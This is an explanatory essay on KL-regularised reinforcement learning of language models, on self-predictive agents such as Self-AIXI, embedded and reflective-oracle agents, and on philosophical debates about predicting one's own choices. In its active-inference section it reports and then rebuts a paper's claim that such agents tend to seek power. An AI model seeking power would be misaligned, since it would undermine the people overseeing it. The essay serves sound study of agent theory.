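Suppose a pretrained model answers a complaint politely 20 per cent of the time, and a polite answer gets a reward of 1 and a curt one gets 0. If β is 1, the trained model is polite 40 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, it is polite 99.98 per cent of the time, but it still chooses among polite answers in the same proportions as the pretrained model did.

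Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without a penalty makes a model degenerate, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well and are not reinforcement learning. Their argument shows that the penalty matters, but not that only one of the two descriptions is correct, since both have the same optimum.

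The penalty also does not guarantee variety. Texts with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the pretrained model gave them, so if it wrote one correct proof 100 times as often as another, the trained model will do the same. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that in common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target distribution is itself concentrated. A model can therefore collapse even when training fully optimises the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the problem to maximising expected reward, and finds that careful tuning of the penalty does not remove it.

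A strong penalty has the opposite drawback. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that the penalty preserves some of the pretrained model's diversity but also keeps the probability of correct steps low if the pretrained model rarely took them. The effect may be modest in practice, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early at the same divergence.

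In the three-cards game, the cards can be treated as a short text that earns a reward of 1 for three diamonds, 1/2 for starting with a heart, and 0 otherwise. When the penalty weight β is 1, the fully trained model opens with a diamond 46 per cent of the time. When β is 0.1, it does so 97 per cent of the time. A strong penalty keeps the model cautious even after training on its own output, because completing the diamonds still counts as a departure from the pretrained model. Repeated retraining without a penalty has no such fixed point of comparison.

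*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectories. The result applies directly to text. But if the agent's tools or users respond unpredictably, reweighting whole trajectories would repeat the drawbridge mistake, because it would also change the odds of their responses.

### What the training changes

The formula for π* gives zero probability to any text that the pretrained model could never write. But a pretrained model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the practical question is whether training finds solutions that the pretrained model would hardly ever produce.

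*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly does not give models new reasoning ability. Nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve were ones their pretrained versions could also solve given enough attempts, and the pretrained models were already likely to write the same solutions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small mathematics model that always chose its most probable next word failed 29 problems before training and solved them afterwards. When the pretrained model sampled its answers, it solved 23.5 per cent of these problems on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. But the same study found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training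 mostly selects among existing solutions when the pretrained model already succeeds, and may produce new ones for problems at the edge of its ability.

If training only selects among answers the pretrained model can already give, it might be possible to get the same results without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sharpens the pretrained model's distribution over complete answers by raising each answer's probability to a power, which favours likely answers, and then samples from the result. This differs from sharpening one word at a time. Suppose a model starts with "First" 40 per cent of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60 per cent of the time, it starts with "Let" and then picks one of ten equally likely continuations. With a power of 4, sharpening the opening word alone gives "Let" 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening complete answers gives "First"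 more than 99 per cent of the time, because each answer that starts with "Let" has a probability of only 6 per cent. The probability of each opening now depends on the sharpened choices that will follow it, rather than the pretrained model's usual ones.

*Reasoning with Sampling* reported results as good as reinforcement learning's on tests of mathematics, coding and science. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much smaller effect. On 500 mathematics problems, the method improved three pretrained models by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points but left them about 8 to 12 points behind their trained versions. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it gave no consistent gain.

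Zhang and colleagues then combined a pretrained model of 4 billion parameters with its trained version. They used the trained model's word wherever the two models' most probable next words differed, which was about 4 per cent of the text, and the pretrained model wrote the rest. On 120 AIME problems, the pretrained model solved 10.0 per cent on a single attempt, the combination 18.4 per cent and the trained model 19.3 per cent.

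The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the pretrained model begin with this word and write the rest by itself raised its success rate to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the full gain. The trained model's opening was thus worth much more when that model also made the later decisions, just as an opening diamond is worth more to a player who will complete the sequence. The later words might have helped after any opening, so this is not direct evidence of incoherence. The full gain did depend on using the trained model's words, since using the pretrained model's own most probable words at the same points of disagreement raised the rate only to 14.7 per cent.

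Post-training also makes models worse at predicting other people. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human feedback lose some of their ability to predict the next word of an arbitrary document. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models also fit human behaviour less well after post-training, a small but consistent effect across model families and sizes. Over successive generations of Qwen models, the pretrained versions fitted human behaviour better, but the gap between them and the instruction-tuned versions grew.

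Whether training makes a model worse at predicting people depends on what the people are doing. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models on how well they predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, the pretrained model predicted people better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the trained one. The trained models did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain that people's choices there are closer to what theory recommends, while choices in later rounds depend on retaliation and on what the players have already done to each other. This is roughly what one would expect if training conditions a model of people on their behaving in ways that others approve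 of.

As these models get worse at predicting other people's words, their own output becomes more regular. Li and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback repeat certain phrases across many answers to the same prompt, and suggest that these phrases act as an implicit plan that keeps a long text coherent. Someone who has read a few of the answers could predict much of the next one. But a model that strongly favours a few texts would repeat itself even without predicting what comes later, so the repetition does not show that the model predicts the rest of its answer when it chooses the first word.

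## Agents that learn a model of their own policy

A model retrained on its own games learns what its previous version did. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, that instead learns from every action it takes and uses the resulting forecast of itself to choose the next one. Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a theoretical standard for general intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and chooses its next action by planning all its future actions to maximise expected reward.

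### Two mixtures and one maximisation

Self-AIXI learns about its environment as AIXI does. It starts with a class of possible environments ν, each with a prior weight w(ν). An environment gives the probability of the next percept e, which is an observation together with a reward, after a history h and an action a. The agent predicts percepts with the weighted average, or *mixture*,

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

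After each percept it multiplies every weight by ν(e | h, a)/ξ(e | h, a), which is Bayes' rule.

Catt and colleagues add a second mixture, over the policies π that the agent might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h).

The agent's *self-model* ζ is a weighted mixture of policies. After each action a, the agent multiplies the weight of each policy π by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so policies that predicted the action better than the mixture did gain weight.

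Let Q(h, a) be the reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and its later actions follow ζ. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. It maximises only over the present action and predicts its later ones, whereas AIXI assumes it will make the best choice at every later step.

The self-model is meant to avoid repeated computation. AIXI searches through its possible futures again at every step, while the self-model retains information from earlier choices. Catt and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a game-playing program that searches for good moves and trains a network to predict the moves its search selects. An exact average over all futures is no easier to compute than a maximum, but the agent can estimate an average from a sample of simulated futures. Finding the maximum requires comparing alternatives at every later step. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI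 outperformed a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

The self-model ζ is a self-prediction in the full sense. It predicts the agent's own actions, and only those actions can confirm it. It can be wrong, because the agent takes the action with the highest Q instead of sampling one from ζ. It also affects which action the agent takes, because Q averages over the later actions that ζ predicts.

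Self-AIXI treats its actions as evidence only about its own policy. The weights it gives to possible environments include no factor for the probability of an action, so it treats its actions as interventions when it updates its beliefs about the environment. This protects it from auto-suggestive delusions.

### A belief that the agent never tests

Suppose an agent plays the same game round after round. If it goes left, it gets a reward of 0.5. If it goes right, it comes to a fork where one path gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent knows all this, and for now we assume it considers only the current round's reward.

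The agent has two hypotheses about itself. Under the "careless" hypothesis, it always goes left at the start and would take the bad turning if it ever reached the fork. Under the "steady" hypothesis, it takes the good turning whenever it reaches the fork. It goes left at the start until it has taken the good turning once, and goes right from then on. The agent gives the steady hypothesis a weight of 0.3, so going right is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Going left is worth 0.5, so the agent goes left.

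Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so their weights don't change, and the agent makes the same choice in every later round. If it reached the fork, it would take the good turning, which is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. It would then reject the careless hypothesis and go right in every later round. The steady hypothesis is therefore exactly correct, but the agent never gives it a weight above 0.3. AIXI would go right in the first round, because it assumes that it will make the best choice at the fork.

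If the agent had started with a weight of 0.6 on the steady hypothesis, it would have gone right, seen itself take the good turning, and earned 1 in every round. With a weight of 0.3, it earns half as much forever, even though it perfectly predicts every action it takes. The logarithmic penalty for its forecasts is zero in every round because it never makes a choice at the fork that could test its forecast.

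The agent's own actions can even make its belief worse. Suppose a steady agent would go right 90 per cent of the time at the start and a careless one 50 per cent. Going left once then lowers the weight of the steady hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.08.

A patient agent might try the fork for the sake of later rounds. Suppose it values all later rounds together F times as much as the current one. Under the original hypotheses, going right is worth 0.3 × (1 + F) + 0.7 × 0.5F and going left is worth 0.5 × (1 + F), so going right is better if F is more than 4/3. This calculation relies on the agent's prediction that it would act on a success. If it expected to go back to the left whatever happened at the fork, the later rounds would be worth the same either way, so it would never try the fork.

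Retraining corrected the false forecast in the three-cards game because the model sometimes opened with a diamond. Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest Q, so it doesn't get this kind of evidence by accident.

### The convergence claim

Catt and colleagues nevertheless claim that Self-AIXI ends up performing as well as AIXI. Let V\*(h) be the value, after history h, of the best policy in the environment mixture ξ, and V(h) the value of Self-AIXI's policy. They claim that the expected difference between the two, over the histories Self-AIXI produces, approaches zero as these histories grow longer.

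The proof starts from the fact that if the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, its self-model comes to predict its actions accurately along the histories it produces. By definition, the action with the highest Q is at least as good as an action drawn from the self-model, so once the self-model matches what the agent does, changing a single action can no longer help much. Catt and colleagues then argue that a policy with this property must be close to optimal.

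That last step is a standard result if no single change would help in *any* situation. In the game with the fork, no single change helps at the start, given what the agent expects to do later. At the fork, a change would help a lot, because the self-model gives the bad turning a 70 per cent probability. But the agent never reaches the fork, so accurate predictions along its actual path don't show what it would do there.

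To cover such cases, Catt and colleagues assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that its shortfall from the optimal value is not much larger after any other action than after the actions it normally takes. The ratio between the two shortfalls must stay below 1/γ, where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. If γ is 0.9, the shortfall may be at most about 11 per cent larger. In a single round of the game, the shortfall according to the self-model is zero after going left, because the round is over, and 0.7 after going right. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments, but it fails in this simple game with two choices.

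The computer scientist Cole Wyeth objected in 2025 that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) report his objection and agree that the off-policy assumption is ad hoc.

### The agent among its own hypotheses

The first step of the proof requires that the agent's policy be one of the policies in its self-model. Game theorists call this kind of condition a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's prior gives the truth positive probability. The agent in the game met this condition, since the steady hypothesis was correct, so a grain of truth is not enough for good performance. Without one, the self-model is not guaranteed to learn to predict even the actions the agent does take.

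The requirement is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its hypotheses. Suppose its only hypothesis is the careless one. The agent then goes left at the start but would take the good turning at the fork. If we add this policy to its hypotheses with a weight of 0.6, going right is worth 0.6, so the agent goes right. The policy we added goes left, so it no longer describes the agent.

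Including every computable policy doesn't help, because the agent that averages over all of them is not itself computable. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain the problem for Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI. It predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over every program that could produce it, with more weight on shorter programs. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and the predictor can't wait for them, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a program will ever finish. But a halting oracle only works for ordinary programs, and the predictor isn't one because it uses the oracle.

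A *reflective oracle* answers questions about what programs output, including programs that consult the oracle. This could lead to a contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering questions about probabilities. Given a program and a number p, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and a random answer is allowed.

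*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that class. The paper develops this class mainly for games, where each player has to predict others who are predicting that player. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this problem in 1993, and for decades researchers solved it only for small classes of strategies. The same construction gives a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers a question Catt and colleagues left open.

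No program can compute the oracle exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate it ever more closely but can't determine how close the approximation is. The solution therefore proves that an agent can have a coherent model of itself, but doesn't prove that anyone could build such an agent. It also doesn't solve the problem at the fork if the true hypothesis starts with too little weight.

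### Learning by acting at random

Kim and Lee deal with the fork by making the agent choose uniformly at random among its available actions with a small probability τ. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q, as before. Every available action therefore has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of available actions.

Suppose τ is 0.1, so the agent goes right at least one round in twenty, whatever it believes. At the fork it takes the good turning 95 per cent of the time. Its hypotheses must allow for random actions, so the steady hypothesis now predicts the good turning with probability 0.95 and the careless hypothesis with probability 0.05. If the agent takes the good turning once, the odds of the steady hypothesis rise by a factor of 19, and its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.89. Going right is now worth 0.85, so the agent goes right by choice from the next round. If it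 takes the bad turning on its first visit, later visits will correct the mistake.

The proof generalises this example. The self-model's average error over the agent's actual behaviour approaches zero. That behaviour includes any rare detour the agent might take, so a large error after the detour would eventually raise the average. Kim and Lee use this argument to replace the off-policy assumption. However, the guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. With two actions and a τ of 0.1, the agent might follow a particular detour of five actions only once in 3.2 million attempts.

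The agent also keeps taking random actions after it has learned everything it needs, so in the game it ends up earning about 0.93 per round instead of 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent will come within a distance ε of the optimum, where ε depends on τ. The theorem still requires a grain of truth, which Kim and Lee use reflective oracles to provide.

Random actions are more dangerous where mistakes are permanent. If one of two actions is always fatal, an agent with a τ of 0.1 has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps. Kim and Lee's standard of optimality does not penalise this, because it compares the agent with the best it could still do from its present position, and a dead agent can do no better. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard partly for this reason, citing a proof that agents that meet the stronger ones are certain to die.

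Kim and Lee's paper discusses Self-AIXI, but its main subject is a new agent called AIQI. AIQI predicts its own return after each possible action, without separate models of its environment and its policy, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. Like a Decision Transformer, it learns from histories that include the returns, but it compares actions rather than imitating them. Its prediction of its return implicitly includes a prediction of its later actions. If AIQI learns from another agent's history, it predicts that agent's later actions instead, so it chooses the action that would be best if that agent made all the later choices. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then perform poorly even where AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same history.

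### An agent inside the world it models

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this separation. Their agents consider possible *universes*, each of which specifies both what the agent will do and what will happen to it. If ρ is a universe, its weight after a history is

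w(ρ | history) ∝ w(ρ) × ∏ₜ ρ(aₜ | past) ρ(eₜ | past, aₜ).

The agent's own actions now affect the weights of its hypotheses about everything else. The same kind of factor as ρ(aₜ | past) produced auto-suggestive delusions when it described an expert, but here it describes the agent itself, and the agent tests its hypotheses on its own history. In the game with the prize and the frog, a universe in which the agent always opens the right box would lose all its weight the first time the agent found a frog.

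The change matters most when other agents resemble this one. Meulemans and colleagues write that agents may be similar because they share an origin, as when developers build several AI systems from the same base model, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to the same task. In either case, the agent's own actions are evidence about what the others will do.

Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to a universe in which the other player always does the same as it does, and 0.4 to one in which the other player tosses a coin. In both universes, its two actions are equally likely. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and its expected payoff is 2.4. If it defects, the other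 player defects with probability 0.8, and its expected payoff is only 1.8, so it cooperates.

An agent with separate mixtures would make the same prediction about the other player whatever it did itself. Defecting would then give it a payoff 2 higher if the other player cooperated and 1 higher if the other player defected. Meulemans and colleagues classify the embedded agent's reasoning as evidential decision theory, and philosophers dispute whether such reasoning is sound.

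Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this state, each agent does approximately the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how much the others resemble it. They distinguish this from an *embedded equilibrium*, in which agents respond to their actual similarities.

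Because of this difference, the problem at the fork can return. Suppose each copy gives a weight of only 0.3 to the universe in which the other does the same, and 0.7 to one in which the other always defects. Cooperating is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and defecting is worth 1, so both copies defect. When a copy defects, the other player defects in both universes, so seeing this happen doesn't change the weights and the copies defect forever. If each gave enough weight to the first universe, both would cooperate and get 3 per round instead of 1.

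Random exploration would not help here, although it did at the fork. A copy that cooperates because of a random draw will usually find that its twin, which draws separately, has defected. At best the copy learns nothing from this, and at worst it concludes that the two are not alike.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect other agents to resemble them somewhat from the start. Their universal version, which uses reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth, gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two equally complicated but unrelated agents, because the description specifies the common part only once. They prove that this prior always creates some statistical dependence between the agent's policy and its environment, so the expectation of resemblance isn't an arbitrary addition.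 But the proof doesn't show that the dependence is strong enough to support cooperation, and the prior also favors players that always defect, because that policy has a very short description.

*New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth's informal summary of his work with Hutter and others, had also noted that applying their results to Self-AIXI suggests an embedded version of AIXI. In the forum discussion *Embedded universal predictive intelligence*, one of the framework's authors wrote that the group had not known about Wyeth's paper.

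Like AIXI, these agents are impossible to compute. Meulemans and colleagues still see them as a theoretical model of current AI agents built on large pretrained networks, because such a network also predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. The resemblance is closest while the network is used for prediction. But the researchers point out that developers usually treat the pretrained network only as a starting point for a policy, and then train it on past rewards without using its predictions to look ahead.

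### Self-AIXI and active inference

Active inference also gives an agent a distribution over its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that the connection between active inference and Self-AIXI is exact. They claim that planning in universal AI amounts to minimising free energy, and that such an agent therefore seeks information and control for their own sake.

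They start by adding a term to Self-AIXI's rule, so that the agent maximises

Q(h, a) − λ log [π\*(a | h)/ζ(a | h)],

where π\* is the optimal policy and λ sets the strength of the new term. They also replace the choice of the best action with a softmax. The average of the logarithm under π\* is KL(π\* ‖ ζ), the divergence of the optimal policy from the self-model. Hayashi and Takahashi find the same divergence in an expression for free energy.

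The rest of the argument concerns *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. They define a variational version of it as

empowerment − KL(π\* ‖ ζ).

As the agent learns to act optimally, its self-model approaches π\* and the divergence approaches zero. The paper concludes that an agent that improves its policy also maximises its empowerment, and therefore tends to seek power.

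The added term weakens the argument. The abstract describes it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the original agent has no such term, and Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that setting λ to zero recovers the original. Computing the term also requires knowing the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI's self-model was meant to make unnecessary.

The term can also make the agent take the bad turning at the fork. The softmax of the rewards, 1 and 0, gives an optimal policy that takes the good turning with probability 0.73, while the self-model gives it 0.3. If λ is 1, the good turning scores 1 − log(0.73/0.3), or 0.11, and the bad one scores 0 − log(0.27/0.7), or 0.96. The bad turning scores higher because the rule as written penalises any action that is more probable under the optimal policy than under the self-model.

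The conclusion about power doesn't follow either. Reducing the divergence to zero raises the variational measure only by making the self-model agree with the optimal policy, which doesn't change how much influence the agent has. If the optimal policy led into a room with a single exit, the divergence would still fall to zero as the agent learned to go there. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments that might support the claim.

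The two theories are more loosely alike in that both let an agent's expectations about its own behaviour affect what it does. But Self-AIXI learns these expectations from its past actions, while in active inference they come mostly from the expected free energy of each plan. Self-AIXI also lacks active inference's bonus for information, and would benefit from one. At the fork, the agent would find out which of its two hypotheses about itself is true, an expected information gain of 0.61. If it added this gain to the reward at full weight, going right would be worth 0.91 instead of 0.3, so the agent would go right and learn how it behaves there.

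## Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents assign a probability to the action they are about to choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that a person has no use for such a probability while she is making up her mind. Suppose the commuter is deciding between the bus and the bicycle. Her colleague can say that she is 75 per cent likely to take the bus, but on Levi's view she should not give herself any such figure until she has decided.

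Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak version of this claim from a strong one. In the weak version, an agent who is still choosing is never certain whether she will take a particular option. In the strong version, she assigns no probabilities to her options. The main defenders of the strong version are Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

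### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's 1977 argument starts from a standard way of measuring belief. Suppose a bet costs £9 and pays £20 if it rains. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell this bet, her betting rate for rain is 9/20, or 0.45, and Spohn takes this rate to be her probability of rain.

The commuter would rather cycle than take the bus, but £4 would change her mind. Someone offers her a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she takes the bus. She would gain £5, so she should buy the bet and take the bus. A bet that costs £4 and pays £6 would gain her only £2, so she should refuse it and cycle. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay, so if she had a betting rate for taking the bus, she should accept both or refuse both. Her choice depends instead on the size of the gain, so she has no such rate. If probabilities are betting rates, she also has no probability for taking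 the bus.

Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes she is certain she will take the bus once she has bought the bet. If she has doubts, she may refuse the bet, because she could lose £10. To have no doubts, she would have to be certain that she will do whatever is best for her, and the weak version of the thesis rules out that kind of certainty.

He then repairs the argument so that it no longer needs this assumption. Offering her the £10 bet raises the chance that she will take the bus, whatever it was before, and a bet cannot measure a probability that the offer changes. This version seems to prove too much, since a bet offered today on what she will do next month would also give her a new reason to do it. That problem disappears if we imagine that she forgets the bet as soon as she has made it. But she cannot forget a bet on a choice she is still making, so the repaired argument stands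 for present choices.

Rabinowicz accepts that the commuter has no betting rates for her present options, but denies that a probability has to be a betting rate. If offering a bet changes the belief it is meant to measure, the measurement fails, but she may still have the belief. Joyce likewise says in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that the case for the thesis relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

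Rabinowicz also describes a kind of bet that would work in principle. The commuter agrees on a price for a bet on the bus, and the other party decides later whether she has to buy it or sell it. As long as she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either option. Suppose the bet pays £20 and she thinks she is 75 per cent likely to take the bus. At a price of £14, she would expect to gain £1 as the buyer and lose £1 as the seller. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two results, she will accept only a price of £15, which reveals her probability. He admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about such things, so the method would have little practical use.

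How much the betting argument proves depends on what probability means. In 1926 Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would choose. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that Spohn's conclusion follows from this definition. A gamble on whether the commuter takes the bus only adds a sum of money to taking the bus, so her response shows what she wants but not what she expects. But they also point out that the definition is easy to extend. If the commuter carries a phone that forecasts her choices from her past behaviour, she and the phone together have a probability for every option.

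### Levi's argument from control

Levi assumes that if the commuter is certain she will not take the bus, then the bus is not an option for her. He adds that if she has probabilities for her options and they match her betting rates, she must be certain to choose the best one. Her best option would then always be her only one. But principles of rational choice have a point only if they sometimes rule out an open option, so Levi denies that she has probabilities for her options.

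He uses a bet to show that she would have to be certain. Suppose she prefers cycling to taking the bus, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she cycles. If the bet costs £9, her best option is to buy it and cycle, which gains her £1. Even at £10 she loses nothing by buying it, because she can get her money back by cycling. She would therefore pay up to £10, which makes her betting rate 1.

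Rabinowicz replies that she may be willing to buy the bet and cycle, but not to buy the bet considered alone. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. If she has any doubt that she will cycle, a bet that costs £10 and pays back at most £10 is a bad purchase. Levi answers that this doubt does not apply, because she controls both the buying and the cycling and chooses them together. Someone who considers the bet alone is waiting to see what she will do, and Levi agrees that such a person can assign probabilities to her own choice.

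Levi is right about what the commuter can choose, but his answer also means that her betting rate doesn't measure her beliefs. She pays the full £10 because she can make sure she wins the bet, so the price reflects her control over the outcome and is little evidence of what she expected before she chose. Levi and Rabinowicz agree that bets on an option the bettor can now choose do not measure belief. Rabinowicz infers that she can have the belief anyway. Levi thinks a probability is useless if she cannot use it to value bets and other options, though he does not claim that having one would be incoherent in itself.

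The premise about certainty is also open to doubt. As Rabinowicz notes, a person can be sure she won't do something because she doesn't expect to think about it. The commuter may be certain she will not resign today and still believe that she might if she considered it seriously. Joyce goes further in a passage that Liu and Price quote, saying that people could not understand themselves as free agents if they couldn't form beliefs about their own acts while deliberating.

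### What the probabilities would be for

Spohn has a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz is what makes the thesis so plausible. A person chooses the option she likes best, however likely she is to choose it. Probabilities for her options would therefore play no part in her choice, so there is no reason to suppose that she has any.

Rabinowicz answers that last night the commuter may well have had a probability for taking the bus, and starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence against it. Unless keeping it does harm, she has no reason to give it up. It may even be useful, because she can spend less time on options that look unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

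Her probabilities can also affect the course of her deliberation, as in the standard puzzle Death in Damascus. A man is certain that Death has correctly predicted whether he will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting for him in that city. If he thinks he is 70 per cent likely to flee to Aleppo, he also thinks that Death is 70 per cent likely to be there, which gives him a reason to stay in Damascus. But as he leans towards staying, Damascus comes to seem more dangerous. Explaining his indecision requires the changing probabilities he assigns to his own choice. Spohn replies that this treats decision theory as a description of how people deliberate, and he thinks it is entirely inadequate for that purpose.

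Both sides agree that the commuter must not argue that she should take the bus because she will probably take it. Liu and Price report that Joyce prevents this by leaving an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. He accepts that such probabilities do nothing to justify the act, but thinks they are needed to explain what causes it.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that the thesis would leave gaps in a person's beliefs about much more than her own acts. The commuter expects to be on time with probability 0.6 if she takes the bus and 0.8 if she cycles. If she also thinks she will be on time today with probability 0.65, her probability of cycling must be (0.65 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60), or 0.25. So if she can't have a probability for cycling, she can't have one for being on time. In Hájek's example, a man is deciding between holidays in Italy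 and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't say how likely she is to worry.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent, and there is no new figure to report yet. They say someone deliberating is in the same position, since she is revising her view of what she will do.

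Marple's case shows that a gap in someone's probabilities need not be irrational. But her old figure is out of date because she has found new evidence. The commuter has found none, so the comparison doesn't explain why she should stop believing what she believed last night. Hájek also points out that the commuter usually has better evidence than anyone else about her own choice, because she knows her own inclinations. It would be odd if her colleague could forecast her choice and she could not.

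### Intending as a way of predicting

Some philosophers hold that deciding to do something is partly predicting that one will do it. Their view has its background in Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. Like a desire, an intention is meant to change the world, not to fit it. If the commuter believes that she will cycle and then takes the bus, her belief was mistaken, but if she intended to cycle, the mistake may lie in what she did. Anscombe also held, however, that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves, which suggests that an intention includes some knowledge of the act.

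David Velleman developed this into the view that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief. The commuter comes to believe that she will cycle, the belief leads her to fetch her bicycle, and so she makes it true. Kieran Setiya also counts an intention as a belief, one that motivates the act it is about. (Active inference explains bodily movement in a similar way.)

Joyce uses Velleman's idea to describe how a choice develops. According to Liu and Price, he supposes that an agent's confidence that she will decide on an option rises and falls with how attractive the option looks. If the bus and the bicycle seem equally good, the commuter is equally confident of deciding on either. When she remembers that the forecast is dry, the bicycle looks better and she grows more confident of deciding on it, until she is certain and has made the decision. Joyce argues that each rise in confidence provides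 its own evidence because it makes the decision more likely, though becoming more confident of almost anything else because it looks attractive would be wishful thinking.

A person can intend something without expecting to succeed. In Donald Davidson's example, a man presses hard as he writes because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, but he isn't confident that he is succeeding. If intending to do something meant believing that one will do it, he would have to believe that he will make ten. A defender of this view can say that the man believes only that he will try. Joyce's distinction between a decision and the act that follows allows this reply, because the man can be certain of his decision and still doubt its result. But the reply weakens the view, since the belief is no longer about what the man intends.

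A person can also predict her own act without intending it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that controls her thoughts and behaviour. The scientists who implanted it tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She predicts the walk but has not decided to take it. The paper distinguishes prediction from decision by their grounds. A decision would also give her a view of her future, but one based on reasons for acting instead of evidence. Velleman can add that her belief about the walk isn't self-fulfilling, because the chip would send her out whatever she believed.

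### When several predictions would come true

If believing that she will cycle leads the commuter to cycle, believing that she will take the bus should lead her to do that instead, so either belief would turn out to be right. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, since the evidence does not require one belief over the other. Under the logarithmic penalty for forecasts, both beliefs would receive a penalty of zero.

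The accuracy of her prediction therefore can't explain why she decides as she does. In Joyce's account, she decides by how attractive the options are, so she still has to compare them, even though self-prediction might have seemed to replace that comparison. Without something like this to guide it, an agent can settle on a prediction that is accurate but bad for it, as Self-AIXI did at the fork.

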